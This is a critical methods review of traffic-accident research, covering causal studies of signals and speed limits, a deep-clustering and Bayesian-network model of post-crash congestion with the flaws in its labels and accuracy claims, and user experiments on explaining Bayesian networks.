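The choice of method still affects the advice that Iowa receives. Iowa State University's *Development of CMFs for Traffic Signal Installation at High-Speed Intersections* (2025) compared 73 high-speed junctions that had signals with 813 that did not. After adjusting for traffic volume, it estimated that signals raise the number of crashes by about 80%, although they reduce broadside collisions. It also reviewed earlier estimates, mostly from before-and-after studies, and 86% of them showed fewer crashes. Signals probably cause some rear-end collisions, because drivers brake for a red light. But traffic volume is only one reason for installing a signal, and if a history of crashes is another, the 80% includes some of the danger that existed before the signals. The study could not use a before-and-after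 design because most of the signals were older than the state's crash records.

A study of German motorways by the economist Maike Metz-Peeters deals with the same problem more directly. She examined whether a speed limit of 120 km/h reduces crashes. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Fewer Traffic Deaths with a Speed Limit of 75* (2025), she divided about half of the network into 500-metre sections and collected data on the road, traffic, weather and region for 2017 to 2019. She then used a causal forest, which combines many decision trees to estimate effects, to compare sections that were similar except for the speed limit.

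She assumes that sections with a limit would, without it, have had more crashes than similar unrestricted sections. She does not claim to have measured every difference between them. Authorities put limits on dangerous stretches, much as the invented town put signals at busy junctions, so the remaining error should make the limits look less effective than they are. In an earlier version of the study, *The effect of speed limits on accident frequency on the German Autobahn*, Metz-Peeters (2022) describes the result as a lower bound. She also left out variables that might violate the assumption, such as features that lead to a limit but also make people drive more carefully.

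The limit reduced crashes with minor injuries by 9%, crashes with severe injuries by 26% and fatal crashes by 35%. If these estimates held for every section without a limit, a general limit would prevent about 53 fatal crashes a year. Metz-Peeters warns that a general limit might work differently from local ones. Drivers might slow down everywhere, preventing more crashes, or they might stop treating a limit as a warning of danger, in which case crashes could increase on the stretches that already have one.

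## Deep clustering joined to a Bayesian network for congestion after accidents

A traffic control room needs to know soon after a crash whether a long queue will form. Accident records rarely include a measurement of that queue, so Talluri and Weidl made their congestion labels for Cambridgeshire with a formula and with a count of nearby accidents. A year later, Talluri, Weidl and Kasuluru (2025) used a neural network to make the labels in *Accident-Driven Congestion Prediction and Simulation*.

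The researchers used deep embedded clustering to sort 50,000 American accident records into two groups, then used SHAP to help label them "high congestion" and "low congestion". They built a Bayesian network of 14 variables to predict these labels and compared four of its predictions with simulated accidents. They report an accuracy of 95.6% and describe the framework as explainable, but they never compared the labels with measurements of real traffic.

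### What the American records contain

The records come from US-Accidents, a collection that Moosavi and others built from live map services. Talluri and colleagues give its size as 1.3 billion accidents between February 2016 and March 2023. This cannot be right, because their introduction puts American crashes in 2018 at 12 million, and seven years at that rate would give fewer than 90 million. *The Weather Paradox* (Bellec, Kaman and colleagues, 2026) gives over 7.7 million, and *TRIDENT-Risk*, a paper on forecasting severe accidents, gives about the same figure for the same period. The error does not affect Talluri and colleagues' results, since they used only a sample from 2022.

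The dataset's size also changes between releases, and sometimes it shrinks. The release with data up to December 2020 had 4.2 million rows, while Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for US Accidents* gives about 2.8 million for the release with data up to a year later. A study that does not name its release is therefore hard to repeat.

A more serious mistake concerns severity, which in this dataset means traffic delay. *accidents and traffic in atlanta*, a personal data-science notebook, reproduces the dataset creator's definition and his rough delay estimates: two and a half minutes for level 1, just over three for level 2, eight for level 3 and 18 for level 4. Students at Carnegie Mellon University warn in a project that the variable does not describe damage to the vehicle.

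Talluri and colleagues nevertheless gave their severity variable states called "minor" and "fatal". Bellec and colleagues make a similar slip. They define severity as delay, but later describe level 4 accidents as fatal or critical and suggest that rain has little effect because careful drivers have less severe crashes. That explanation is sensible for injuries but much weaker for delays, because a scrape on a busy bridge could hold up far more people than a fatal crash on an empty road at night.

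The dataset therefore already has a rough measure of congestion. Talluri and colleagues used it as an input to the clustering, along with the weather, the time and the type of place. They could instead have used it as the label or to check the label.

The duration of an accident has a similar problem. The creator defines the end time as when the accident's effect on traffic ended, so a controller cannot know the duration when the first report comes in. Some of the recorded durations also look artificial. Of the first five accidents in the Atlanta notebook, all from February 2016, four lasted exactly 30 minutes. The 2022 records may be better, but an analyst would want to check them before treating duration as a measurement.

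### How deep embedded clustering works

Xie, Girshick and Farhadi (2015) proposed deep embedded clustering in *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis*. K-means relies on distances, which depend on how the analyst describes each record. Deep embedded clustering uses a neural network to find a new description in which the groups are easier to separate.

The process starts with an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder turns each record into a short list of numbers, and the decoder produces an approximate copy of the record from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt records (the reconstruction loss), so the list has to preserve most of the information. Xie and colleagues compressed images of handwritten digits from 784 numbers to 10. They then discarded the decoder and ran k-means on the compressed images to find a starting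 centre for each cluster.

Talluri and colleagues reduced 23 features to 19 numbers, which is hardly any compression. However, the input probably had more than 23 numbers if the software gave each category its own column.

Next, the method gives each record a share in every cluster, which Xie and colleagues call a soft assignment. If d is the distance from record i to the centre of cluster j, the share is:

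q_ij = [1 / (1 + d²)] / sum of the same expression over all clusters

Suppose an accident's squared distances from two centres are 2 and 6. The expression gives 1/3 for the nearer centre and 1/7 for the other. Dividing each by their sum, the accident belongs 70% to the nearer cluster and 30% to the other.

The method then calculates a more decisive version of these shares, called the target distribution:

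p_ij = (q_ij² / f_j) / sum of the same expression over all clusters

Here f_j is the total of all records' shares in cluster j. If the two clusters have equal totals, f_j cancels out. Squaring then turns the record's share of 0.7 in the first cluster into a target of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845, and its share of 0.3 in the second into a target of about 0.155.

Xie and colleagues divide by f_j, which favors smaller clusters, to stop large ones from distorting the compressed space. If the first cluster held 79% of the total and the second 21%, the first cluster's target for the same accident would be 0.59, lower than its present share of that accident.

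Finally, training reduces the gap between the shares and the targets, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all records and clusters of p_ij × log(p_ij / q_ij)

The result is zero when the two match. For the accident with equal-sized clusters, it is about 0.057, using natural logarithms. Training lowers the result by adjusting the encoder and the centres so that the accident lies closer to its nearer centre. The software then calculates new targets and repeats the process. Xie and colleagues stopped when fewer than 0.1% of records changed cluster between rounds.

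The method learns from its own confident guesses, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they assume most of these guesses are correct. They could test this because their data was already labelled. On handwritten digits, the clusters matched the right digit for 84.3% of images, compared with 53.5% for ordinary k-means. K-means on the autoencoder's compressed images reached 81.8%, so most of the improvement came from the compression and only a little from the sharpening.

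The method confused fours with nines, and it grouped some animal photographs by pose when the researchers wanted to group them by species. Pose is a real pattern in a photograph, but nothing in the method specifies which pattern the analyst cares about. Two clusters of accidents could likewise separate motorway ramps from city streets, or day from night, and have little to do with queues.

Talluri and colleagues changed the original method by keeping the reconstruction loss while the clusters formed, to preserve the local structure of the data. *Unsupervised Deep Learning-based clustering for Human Activity Recognition* (2022) does the same. Talluri and colleagues also print the KL formula with p and q swapped. In the example, the swap would change the result from 0.057 to 0.066, so it may be a misprint or a harmless variation.

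Talluri and colleagues then used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings and abandons unpromising ones early. They judged their clusters by the silhouette score. Xie and colleagues had avoided tuning their method to each dataset because, without labels, there are no correct answers to judge the settings against.

### Whether the clusters are better than k-means

The silhouette score compares a record's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster:

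s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The average distance to the other records in the same cluster is a, and the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster is b. If a is 2 and b is 4, the record scores 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the score for a clustering is an average over its records. Talluri and colleagues report these results:

| Method | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 4 clusters | 5 clusters | 6 clusters |
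|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.126 |
| Deep embedded clustering | 0.301 | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.131 | 0.133 |
| The same, tuned with Optuna | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.194 |

At two clusters, the tuned method has a silhouette score of 0.490 and k-means 0.114, but some of this gap may arise because the encoder changes the distances used to calculate the score. Suppose four accidents lie on a line at positions 0, 2, 3 and 5, with the first two in one cluster and the last two in the other. The average silhouette score is 0.25. If an encoder moves the accidents to 0, 1, 4 and 5, the score rises to about 0.75, although each cluster contains the same accidents.

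Talluri and colleagues do not state which features they used to measure the distances. If they used the original features for k-means and the 19 compressed numbers for deep clustering, the comparison favours deep clustering. *Mining Electronic Health Records to Investigate Effectiveness of Ensemble Deep Clustering* (2026) explains that the clustering loss is meant to produce a compressed space in which the clusters lie further apart. A high score in that space shows that the training worked, but not that the groups are more meaningful than those from k-means.

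Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, prove a general version of this objection. A measure can rank groupings correctly within each of two spaces and still put the worse grouping first when scores are compared across them. This also affects the comparison between the tuned and untuned versions, because each set of settings produces its own space. Scoring the groupings on the original data does not fully solve the problem, because distances become less informative as the number of features grows. Wang and Ye therefore recommend selecting spaces that largely agree on the ranking, then scoring all the groupings in those same spaces.

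Talluri and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one measure and suggest adding the Davies–Bouldin or Calinski–Harabasz index. Both indices also depend on distances, so they would need the same precaution.

Even if every score is comparable, the tuned results give little reason to choose two clusters, because three clusters score 0.484 and four score 0.469. With four clusters, the labels "high" and "low" would not have been enough. The researchers would have had to decide what distinguished the middle groups, and might have found that the clusters did not follow congestion at all.

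### How a cluster became "high congestion"

The clustering produced groups numbered 0 and 1. To name them, the researchers used SHAP to find which features pushed an accident towards cluster 0. They list traffic signals, junctions, crossings, precipitation, severity and severe weather. Because these features cause delays, they labelled the cluster "high congestion".

Such SHAP values can explain why a record belongs to cluster 0, but the researchers relied on their own judgement to link the cluster to congestion. They write that the profiling ensures that the labels accurately represent traffic conditions, but the only traffic data used in this step were the reported severity and duration. They also describe the profile inconsistently. In one paragraph they report negative SHAP values for traffic signals in cluster 0, and in the next they list traffic signals among the features with high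 positive values.

Precipitation is a doubtful sign of congestion in this dataset. Bellec and colleagues found correlations close to zero between the reported delay and every weather variable in their sample of about 500,000 accidents, and more than a quarter of the precipitation values were missing. Rain may still slow traffic in ways that the four-level delay scale cannot show, especially as 79.6% of the accidents were at level 2, but an analyst would need evidence of a link in these records before using rain to identify congested accidents.

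### What the 95.6% measures

After naming the clusters, the researchers built the Bayesian network. They used SHAP to choose the most important features, converted continuous values into categories, and used a hill-climbing search to find the arrows within limits they had set in advance. The network was meant to predict whether an accident was labeled "high" or "low".

It identified 99.02% of the "high" cases (its sensitivity) and 82.97% of the "low" ones (its specificity). Since overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two, the share of "high" cases, h, follows from:

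0.9902 × h + 0.8297 × (1 − h) = 0.9564

This gives h = 0.79. A model that always predicted "high" would be right about 79% of the time without using any information about the accident. Its error rate would be 21%, compared with 4.4% for the Bayesian network. The other published scores agree with this calculation. But the network mislabels about one in six "low" cases, which the overall accuracy does not show.

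The researchers do not report whether they set some records aside for testing. If they measured the network's accuracy on the records they used to train it, its accuracy on new accidents could be lower.

The main problem is that the labels came from the model's own inputs, and a separate test set would not solve it. The 95.6% therefore shows how well the Bayesian network reproduces the clustering. Suppose an analyst labels every accident at a crossing in the rain "high congestion" and all others "low". A model given the location and weather can score 100%, even if traffic flowed freely past every accident. Here a neural network assigns the labels, which makes the same problem harder to see. SHAP even helped select the features that best distinguish the clusters, and the Bayesian network then used those features to predict the cluster.

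The 79% share of accidents labelled "high" congestion is itself a reason for doubt. In the sample that Bellec and colleagues used, only 19.5% of accidents were at level 3 or 4, where the typical delay is about eight minutes or more. The 2022 sample may differ somewhat, but a share as large as 79% means that either the threshold for "high" is very low or the label measures something else.

Bellec and colleagues also show how hard the problem becomes when the reported delay is the target instead of an input. They used a boosted tree model to predict the four severity levels from weather, time and place. It reached 78.2% accuracy, slightly below the 79.6% from always answering "level 2". This is partly because they weighted the training towards rare levels, which usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. Even so, the model found only 13% of the accidents with the longest delays.

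### The same test in Cambridgeshire

Talluri and Weidl (2024) tested two kinds of label on the same police records. With two classes, the Bayesian network classified 89% of accidents correctly when a formula produced the labels, and 52% when the labels were based on the number of accidents nearby. With three classes, it classified 66% and 45% correctly.

Talluri and Weidl set the threshold for nearby accidents to make the two classes roughly equal, so 52% is about what guessing would achieve. They attribute the gap to the second label, which used only map coordinates and had little to do with the other features. A version of the network that learned its arrows entirely from the data reached 71%, but they rejected it because its probability tables were too large.

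The formula was easier to predict because one of its three inputs, injury severity, was also among the network's 17 variables, and the formula squared severity to give it extra weight. The network's 99.1% probability of high congestion for a fatal accident with many casualties therefore largely reflects the researchers' decision to weight severity heavily in the label.

The formula also contradicts the reasoning behind it. Talluri and Weidl argue that an accident on a road with a high speed limit can cause worse congestion because help takes longer to arrive. But the speed limit is in the denominator, so a higher limit lowers the calculated congestion. They later report more congestion on urban roads and attribute it to heavier traffic. The formula doesn't include traffic volume, and urban roads usually have lower speed limits, so at least part of this finding comes from the formula.

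The Bayesian network's accuracy of 89% is slightly above the 88% for logistic regression, but its recall is 0.72, compared with 0.98. The two recall figures probably refer to opposite classes, because the scores for logistic regression and the other models fit a class that makes up about 70% of the records, while those for the network fit one that makes up about 31%. The precision and recall columns therefore cannot show which model is better. Always choosing the larger class would apparently be right about 70% of the time, so the network, at 89%, seems to have learned a good deal about the formula.

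An engineer can at least find the mistake about speed limits by reading the formula. The American labels come from a neural network, and nobody could find a similar mistake by reading its weights.

### Reading the four scenarios

The researchers entered four sets of evidence into the American network to show what it had learned. They later simulated the same accidents in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), an open-source program that models individual vehicles on a road network.

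| Scenario | Evidence | "High", as first reported | "High", beside the simulation | Average wait | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Minor" severity, crossing, off-peak, moderate duration | 48.08% | 48.04% | 42.8 s | 45 m |
| 2 | As scenario 1, but "fatal" | 79.88% | 79.88% | 64.6 s | 75 m |
| 3 | No junction, crossing, morning peak, very short duration | 48.26% | 57.01% | 42.6 s | 40 m |
| 4 | As scenario 3, but with a junction | 98.12% | 98.12% | 89.3 s | 120 m |

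Talluri and colleagues conclude from the first two scenarios that severity has a significant impact on congestion. Since severity means delay in these data, this amounts to finding that accidents with long reported delays are more likely to be in the group named "high congestion", which is close to a tautology.

About 79% of all accidents have the "high" label, so the four pieces of evidence in scenario 2 together barely change the probability, which is 79.88%. Scenario 1 is more unusual because its probability is well below average.

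Adding a junction multiplies the odds of the "high" label by about 56, while changing the severity from "minor" to "fatal" multiplies them by only about four. If the clusters represented congestion, the reported delay should be one of the strongest signals. The clusters seem to depend heavily on the type of place, much as the clusters of animal photographs depended partly on pose. Four scenarios are too few to be sure, and the effect of each feature may depend on the others.

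The word "junction" can also mislead. Moosavi and colleagues use it for a highway ramp, exit or entrance within 100 metres of the accident. They identify ordinary street intersections by a crossing, stop sign or traffic signal within 30 metres. Scenario 4 therefore describes an accident near both a highway ramp and a crossing. The researchers do not report how many of their 50,000 records fit this description. In the first release of the dataset, only 27.5% of accidents had any such feature nearby. The 98.12% may rest on few cases, as with the pedestrian collisions in Granada.

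### What the simulation can confirm

Talluri and colleagues say the simulated results closely match the network's predictions. A simulation can be a good test of a prediction only if its settings are chosen independently of the expected result. In scenario 4, the settings made long waits almost certain. The researchers write that they timed the accident in the peak period to ensure a high impact. They also gave the crashed vehicle a length of 80 metres and a speed of zero so that it would block the road, and added pedestrians crossing the lanes to cause further delay.

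The paper gives these details only for scenario 4. In the Bayesian network, scenario 4 differs from scenario 3 only in having a junction nearby. If scenario 3 was simulated with a normal car and fewer pedestrians, those differences could account for the longer queue in scenario 4. The simulated road also has an intersection, while the variable in the data refers to a highway ramp.

The researchers report two different probabilities of high congestion for scenario 3. The figure is 48.26% where they introduce the scenarios, which makes "low" the more likely answer, but 57.01% beside the simulation results, where the prediction is "high". The simulation fits 48.26% better, because scenario 3 had a slightly shorter queue and wait than scenario 1, which the network classed as "low". With 57.01%, the network classes two accidents differently even though they had almost the same effect on simulated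 traffic.

The researchers also report a root mean square error between 0.029 and 0.052 for each scenario, without explaining which quantities it compares. Those quantities cannot be the network's probability and the simulated congestion index, which differ by at least 0.13 in every scenario. An index and a probability need not be equal, and one simulated accident cannot confirm or refute a probability of 48%. To test the network's probabilities, the researchers would have to simulate many accidents with realistic variations, decide beforehand what counts as high congestion, and count how often it occurred.

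A run without an accident would also help. In scenario 1, which the network classifies as "low", traffic averaged 3.22 metres per second, or less than 12 km/h. Without such a run for comparison, a reader cannot tell how much of this slowness came from the accident and how much from the traffic signals and the volume of vehicles.

Talluri and colleagues list some of these problems as limitations. They mention the simulation's simplified assumptions and fixed road layouts, and possible regional bias from using only American data. They plan to add live sensor data and test the model in other cities.

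### What the network explains and what stays opaque

A user can learn more from this Bayesian network than from a neural network alone. She could discover, for example, that junctions matter far more than reported delay and ask the researchers why.

The encoder, which a user cannot read, sets the boundary between the two clusters, and the Bayesian network was only trained to reproduce it. Talluri and colleagues acknowledge that the compressed features were hard to interpret because they are abstract, and they used SHAP to connect the clusters to the original inputs. The readable part of the system therefore depends on a black box and a post-hoc explanation of it. In the latent class clustering of the Granada accidents, by contrast, a reader could work out from the published percentages why an accident belonged to its group.

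The arrangement resembles what Rudin criticises, a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. On that reading, the 95.6% measures how closely the Bayesian network reproduces the clustering. The two disagree on 4.4% of records, which would be about 2,200 accidents in the full sample. Even perfect agreement would not show that the clusters are related to queues.

The same records can yield better labels. *Accident Impact Prediction based on a deep convolutional and recurrent neural network*, which Moosavi co-wrote, used 48,109 congestion reports from Los Angeles that give the delay in minutes. The researchers trained a small neural network on these reports to estimate the delay from an event's severity, duration and length of affected road. They then applied it to accidents and split the estimated delays at the median to create the labels. These labels are still estimates, and they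 rest on the assumption that accidents and ordinary jams behave alike, but they are based on reported delays.

The same researchers then used data from the preceding eight hours to try to predict whether an accident would happen in a five-kilometre square during the next two hours and how much delay it would cause. Their model found half of the high-impact cases, but only 4% of its high-impact warnings were correct. This figure is not directly comparable with the 95.6%, because predicting an accident is much harder than labelling one that has already happened. Still, results can look very different when a model has to predict something it has not already received as an input.

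Road sensors would measure congestion more directly. *Towards Resilient Transportation* (2025) matched US-Accidents with data from the California transport department's road sensors. An analyst could label each accident with the difference between speeds after it and normal speeds at the same place and hour. The analyst would leave out severity and duration, which nobody knows when the accident is first reported, and test the Bayesian network on later accidents. Its accuracy would probably fall well below 95.6%, but a control room could then see how often the network predicts a real queue.

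## Experiments on whether people understand Bayesian networks

The case for using Bayesian networks in accident analysis depends on people being able to understand them. Researchers have tested this in a few experiments since the early 1990s, mostly with small networks and participants who had little experience with Bayesian networks. Explanations added to the diagram helped participants answer many questions, and participants usually liked them. The experiments don't establish whether explanations help people notice that a network is wrong.

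### A scored test of four displays

For *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) recruited people in Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone first took a tutorial on a network about a car battery and had to answer at least half of its questions correctly to continue. At this stage, 55 people failed, dropped out or ran out of time. The other 124 had therefore grasped the basics, although 95 of them rated their experience with Bayesian networks as low or none.

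The researchers randomly assigned these participants to four groups of 30 to 32. The first group saw a standard display, with a diagram and bars for the probabilities. The second also had a written explanation, the third had colours and animations on the diagram, and the fourth had both.

One of the two test networks concerns an invented skin condition. Visiting a certain beach or using a certain sunscreen can affect the risk, and people who go to the beach are more likely to use the sunscreen. The condition can cause bruising and peeling, and a genetic mutation can also cause peeling. The researchers made two versions of each network with different correct answers, so that participants could not find them by common sense alone.

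The explanations measure what each finding (a piece of evidence) adds to everything else the user knows:

contribution of a finding = P(target | all findings) − P(target | all findings except this one)

Learning that someone used the sunscreen, for example, makes it more likely that they went to the beach, which raises the probability of the condition by 32 percentage points. The sunscreen also slightly protects the skin, which lowers the probability by 4 points, so the net contribution of this evidence is 28 points.

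Contributions defined in this way do not always sum to the total change in probability. On the invented road with speeding drivers and wet surfaces, the probability of speeding rose from 10% to 39.3% after a severe injury and fell to 21.7% if the road was also wet. The wet road contributes 21.7 − 39.3 = −17.6 points. The injury contributes 21.7 − 10 = 11.7 points, because a wet road alone would leave the probability at 10%. The sum is −5.9 points, although the two findings together raised the probability by 11.7 points. An analyst who added the contributions would wrongly conclude that the evidence made speeding less likely.

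Nyberg and colleagues deal with such cases by also describing what a finding would contribute without the others. SHAP would average over both orders and assign 20.5 points to the injury and −8.8 to the wet road. These figures add up correctly, but they don't show that the wet road matters only because of the injury.

Participants answered 40 multiple-choice questions worth one mark each. On three types of question, explanations raised the average mark by 0.21 to 0.51 per question. The table gives the odds of a correct answer with each explanation, divided by the odds with the standard display.

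| Question | Text and visuals | Text only | Visuals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much one finding changes the probability | 13.5 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| How two causes of the same effect alter each other's importance | 5.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| How much influence travels along each path | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

An odds ratio of 13.5 would raise a 40% chance of a correct answer to 90%, and a ratio of 2.7 would raise it to 64%. All nine improvements were statistically significant. A gain of 0.51 marks means that the group with the standard display got fewer than half of those questions right, which is evidence against the idea that people can understand a Bayesian network without further explanation.

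The gains are large partly because the explanations nearly gave away the answers. One question asked which of four findings would most increase the probability of the skin condition. The written explanation listed the findings in order of importance, with the sunscreen first, so participants only had to read the first line to answer.

No explanation measurably helped on questions that required participants to extend the reasoning by a step. In one, they had to work out what it would mean if somebody had also eaten an ice cream, which people at the beach were more likely to do. The text described the path from the beach to the skin condition, but participants had to connect the ice cream to the beach themselves. Nyberg and colleagues attribute the failure to the short training. With only three such questions, the experiment could also have missed a small improvement.

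The evidence for combining text and visuals is weaker than the evidence for providing some explanation. The combined display clearly beat visuals alone on questions about single findings. The paper also reports a significant advantage over text alone on path questions, but its detailed results give a p-value of 0.075, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The comparison between text and visuals was also slightly uneven, because the questions were in words and the visual group happened to score lower on a test of spatial reasoning.

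Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a few small, handmade networks of yes-or-no variables and recruited few experienced users. They also wrote the explanations by hand, and they expect their approach to work poorly on large networks because it describes every arrow along a path.

Another limit they mention is that the display, unlike ordinary Bayesian network software, did not let participants enter evidence or open the probability tables. This may exaggerate the benefit, because with those functions the first group could have removed the sunscreen from the evidence, watched the probability fall and found its contribution without any text.

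### Generating an explanation automatically

A road agency could not write an explanation by hand for every accident. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, developed a method that generates the text. A factor argument is a path, or several joined paths, along which evidence changes the probability of the variable that the user asks about. The software estimates how strongly each argument supports a particular value of that variable:

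strength = log (support for that value / average support for the other values)

It then presents the strongest arguments first and describes their strength in words, using "strongly" for values above 1, "moderately" for 0.5 to 1 and "weakly" for 0.1 to 0.5.

The difficult part is deciding which paths to describe together. In one of the paper's examples, two events each have a 50% chance, and a third happens only if both do. The third event starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Learning that one of the two events happened triples those odds, which gives 50%. If both happened, the third event is certain, but software that treated them as separate arguments would triple the odds twice and arrive at 75%. The software therefore compares the result of adding up the separate arguments with the effect of considering them jointly, and keeps them together if the difference is too large. It would need to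 do the same for an accident that happens only with both ice and speed.

The strengths are only estimates. Sevilla and colleagues tested the method on seven standard networks with 5 to 37 variables, using 200 random queries for each. Probabilities rebuilt from the factor arguments differed by an average of 0.07 to 0.14 from those that a standard algorithm calculated. The two sets of probabilities ranked the queries in nearly the same order, but the method tended to overstate the strength of arguments.

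This brings back the problem of faithfulness, which Bayesian networks were supposed to avoid. The text comes from a second calculation that can differ from the network's answer by ten percentage points or more. The method also slows quickly as networks grow, and the researchers recommend it for networks with around 20 variables and fairly simple connections. The American congestion network, with 14 variables, might be small enough.

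To find out whether people liked the explanations, the researchers asked 25 computer scientists and engineers from their own professional network to compare three displays, and kept the answers of 21. On a five-point scale for how well each display helped them understand the change in probability, factor arguments scored 4.10. A plain statement of the result scored 3.24, and an older method that sorts evidence into supporting and opposing factors scored 3.15. Participants also voted for the display that helped them most, and factor arguments received 27 of the 41 votes. Most people voted twice, once for each of two scenarios, so this is weaker evidence than 41 votes from different people. No question tested whether participants had understood correctly.

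### A car accident explained to the public

Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, tested factor arguments on a wider group of 124 people recruited through Prolific, all educated to at least technical or community college level. Participants took a five-question quiz after an illustrated introduction and a video.

About 84% identified a correct causal statement from the arrows, and 85% knew that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of an arrow. Only 65% recognised an example of a node, the point in the diagram that stands for a variable. The correct answer was "Patient lives in a polluted area", but 16 people chose an arrow, and 22 chose the probability that a patient has lung cancer. An analyst reading an accident network might similarly confuse the variable "speeding" with the probability that the driver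 was speeding.

Babakov and colleagues removed three people for poor or AI-generated answers, eight for finishing too quickly and 25 for scoring below four in the quiz. The ratings therefore come from 88 people who had mostly understood the lesson. Excluding the others is reasonable for judging an explanation, but it makes the results less representative of the general public.

The main task used part of a well-known network about car accidents and insurance costs. In one scenario, a car has anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. Participants saw how these facts changed the estimated damage to the car. Without evidence, the most likely level of damage is "none", at 73.26%, and severe damage has a probability of 12.8%. With all three facts, the probability of severe damage rises to 55.3%. This multiplies its odds by 8.4, from about 0.147 to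 1.237.

The explanation described two paths. In the one printed in the paper, anti-lock brakes make a mild accident more likely, while the high medical cost makes a severe one more likely. Together they shift the estimate slightly towards a severe accident, which "weakly" raises the probability of severe damage.

If "weakly" is used as Sevilla and colleagues defined it, and their logarithms are natural, this path multiplies the odds by at most about 1.65, which would raise the probability of severe damage from 12.8% to roughly 20%. Most of the increase to 55.3% must then come from the other path or from errors in the approximation. Several participants noticed that the words did not match the numbers. Babakov and colleagues explain that the text describes each path separately, while the diagram shows only the final result of all the evidence.

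The missing airbags complicate the example further. Without airbags, even a moderate accident could lead to a large medical bill, so the bill is weaker evidence of a severe one. This effect is called "explaining away". The researchers had left it out of the introduction because they thought the public might find it too difficult.

### Higher ratings and better judgement

Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues conclude that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust compared with predictions alone, but their design cannot establish this because everyone saw the unexplained prediction first. By the time they read the explanation, participants had had longer to think about the case, and no comparison group saw the prediction twice without an explanation.

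Participants also rated entirely different statements before and after the explanation, so the study has no before-and-after measure of trust. Beforehand, they rated whether the prediction was clear and well justified, and whether they needed an explanation. Afterwards, they rated whether the explanation was clear, whether it helped them understand, and whether it "increases my trust". Anyone who found the explanation helpful is also likely to agree with the trust statement.

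The study also did not test whether people could spot a wrong prediction, so even a real increase in trust would not have shown that their judgement had improved. Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly asked about perceptions and that people might respond differently if they had to rely on a prediction for a high-stakes decision.

Ratings of explanations can be a poor guide to understanding. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested explanations of programs that learn by trial and error by asking people to identify a program's goal. People rated two kinds of explanation similarly for ease and understanding, but their accuracy differed by about 20% between the two. With one of them, though, more confident people were also more often right.

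Nyberg and colleagues found in their own experiment that participants who scored higher on the questions tended to give higher usability ratings. The correlation was moderate, at 0.41, so differences in scores accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in ratings (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Participants with explanations gave the display an average usability rating of 57.7 to 60.3 out of 100, compared with 50.2 for the standard display.

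### Stories and "what if" explanations

*What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) compared four explanation methods using a network about a homicide. In early results, the 20 participants found the bare network and an explanation built around possible scenarios easiest to understand. Eleven said that the network itself gave them the most insight. Thirteen could draw no conclusion from a method that presented the evidence in a table with three levels of detail.

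The Dutch team recorded whether people felt able to reach a conclusion, and people can find a diagram easy while misreading it. These results therefore don't necessarily contradict Nyberg and colleagues, whose participants did worst with the bare network. The published version of the Dutch study, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), says it measured perceived understanding. Nyberg and colleagues say it also tested comprehension, which seems too generous. The homicide network came from the paper that introduced the scenario method, which may have given that method an advantage.

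*From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested stories more directly. The study gave 240 people causal diagrams with either a direct explanation or a story containing the same facts, then measured their accuracy. The main analysis estimated an odds ratio of 1.55 in favour of stories, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 7.10, so stories could have improved accuracy a lot or reduced it considerably. A second analysis, which estimated the average effect across the population, gave 1.89, with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48. The evidence that stories help therefore depends on the choice of statistical method.

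The advantage was clearest when people had to decide which variables to adjust for to estimate a cause's total effect. A story about why a town put signals at its busiest junctions might therefore help an engineer compare junctions with and without signals.

Another possibility is to tell users what would have changed the outcome. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*, showed 49 participants pairs of such statements about heartburn, a bank loan and a car accident. In each pair, one statement changed a direct cause of the outcome, and the other changed something further back that the researchers thought a person could more easily control. Participants preferred the statement about what they themselves considered easier to change in 402 of 637 answers (63%), and in 64% of answers about the accident.

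The participants never saw the networks, and the study measured only which statements they found more useful. What people can change also depends on their role. A driver can slow down or buy a car with better brakes, while a road engineer can change the surface or the lighting. Explanations drawn from the same accident network would therefore have to include different statements for each of them, and all of these statements would depend on the arrows being causal.

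### Diagnosing patients and building networks

In the early 1990s, Suermondt and Cooper ran an experiment that was closer to real decision-making. *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* tested INSITE, a program that showed which findings and chains of reasoning produced a network's answer. The experiment used a 37-variable network for interpreting monitor readings during surgery. Six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students each assessed ten cases, first on their own and then with the computer's advice. Each person saw explanations for half of the cases.

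This gave 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without. After seeing the advice, participants added wrong diagnoses in one assessment with explanations and in seven without. An anaesthetist compared their planned actions before and after the advice and judged that they acted more confidently with explanations.

Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases in which the network ranked the correct diagnosis first, so better performance meant closer agreement with the computer. An explanation that only made people more willing to follow the computer would have scored well. The researchers recognised this and left open whether explanations would create false confidence when the network was wrong. Their significance tests also treated the 130 assessments as independent, although they came from only 13 people.

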